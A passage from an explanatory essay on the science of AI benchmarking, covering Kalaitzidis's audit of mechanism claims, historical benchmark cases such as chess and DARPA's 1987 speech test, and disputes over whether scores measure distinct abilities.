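2. Identify the theories behind the claim. One of those the proposal draws on is cybernetics, which treats learning as the correction of errors through feedback.
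3. Work out what each theory requires. In cybernetics, a system's actions must change its surroundings, and the result must change what it does next.
4. Check whether the proposed tests can distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that doesn't. One proposed test compares how many attempts a system and a person need to learn a new task. Kalaitzidis argues that a system could pass because of its earlier training, so a better test would interrupt the feedback and measure whether learning suffers.

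The audit applies only to claims about how a system does something. If developers claim only that a system learns new tasks in as few attempts as a person, counting attempts tests the claim directly.

Kalaitzidis also says researchers should reject his method if its tests can't separate systems that have the required mechanism from systems that only imitate the results, or if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. He hasn't compared his tests with ordinary benchmarks in this way, but the taxi experiments come close. The shortest-route and random-walk models did about equally well on the ordinary measure, making legal turns. The distinction metric, which came from automata theory, rated the shortest-route model far lower, consistent with that model's much worse performance on detours.

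AI's history has examples for and against the idea that benchmarks protect the dominant approach. Raji and colleagues describe how chess led researchers in the 1960s to focus on searching through possible moves and neglect other methods. But according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI of the time could not beat simple statistical methods, and the poor results contributed to a long decline in AI research. Kalaitzidis could reply that speech recognition has clear right answers, and that his argument mainly concerns open-ended abilities such as autonomous learning. Chollet's puzzles are a harder case for him, because they were meant to test a general ability and o3's score on them led Chollet to revise his theory.

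### Where the positions conflict

According to Stanford AIMS Lab, critics and defenders of benchmarks are often both right, because they want different things from a score. Hardt wants to know which of two methods is better, while Raji and colleagues want to know what abilities a model has. A person can accept that ImageNet ranked architectures correctly and still deny that it measured visual understanding.

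The conflict between Freiesleben's proposal and the results of Zhang and colleagues is harder to resolve. If a single number for each model accounts for nearly all its scores, a reasoning benchmark may correlate as strongly with a test of emotional intelligence as with a test of working memory. Freiesleben's check would then fail, and the scores would give little reason to distinguish the abilities in the human theory. Differences in model size might be responsible, as Kearns's work suggests. Researchers could test this by comparing models of similar size after equal preparation. If reasoning and emotional intelligence then separated as they do in people, the results would support the human theory. If the abilities separated differently, the theory would need revision, as Mancoridis and colleagues would expect. If one number still accounted for the scores, a ranking of the models would contain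 most of the information in these benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about how much theory a benchmark needs at the start. Freiesleben and Kalaitzidis both want researchers to specify the ability before they write the test. Chang's epistemic iteration allows a cruder start, as with thermometers, which people used long before they had a sound theory of temperature. Freiesleben's position is partly compatible with this, because he expects researchers to revise the network as results come in. But using a crude benchmark doesn't necessarily reveal its faults. More testing on MNLI would not have shown that some of the hundred BERTs almost always ignored word order. McCoy and colleagues found this only because they had a specific hypothesis about shortcuts and wrote items that models would fail if it was right.
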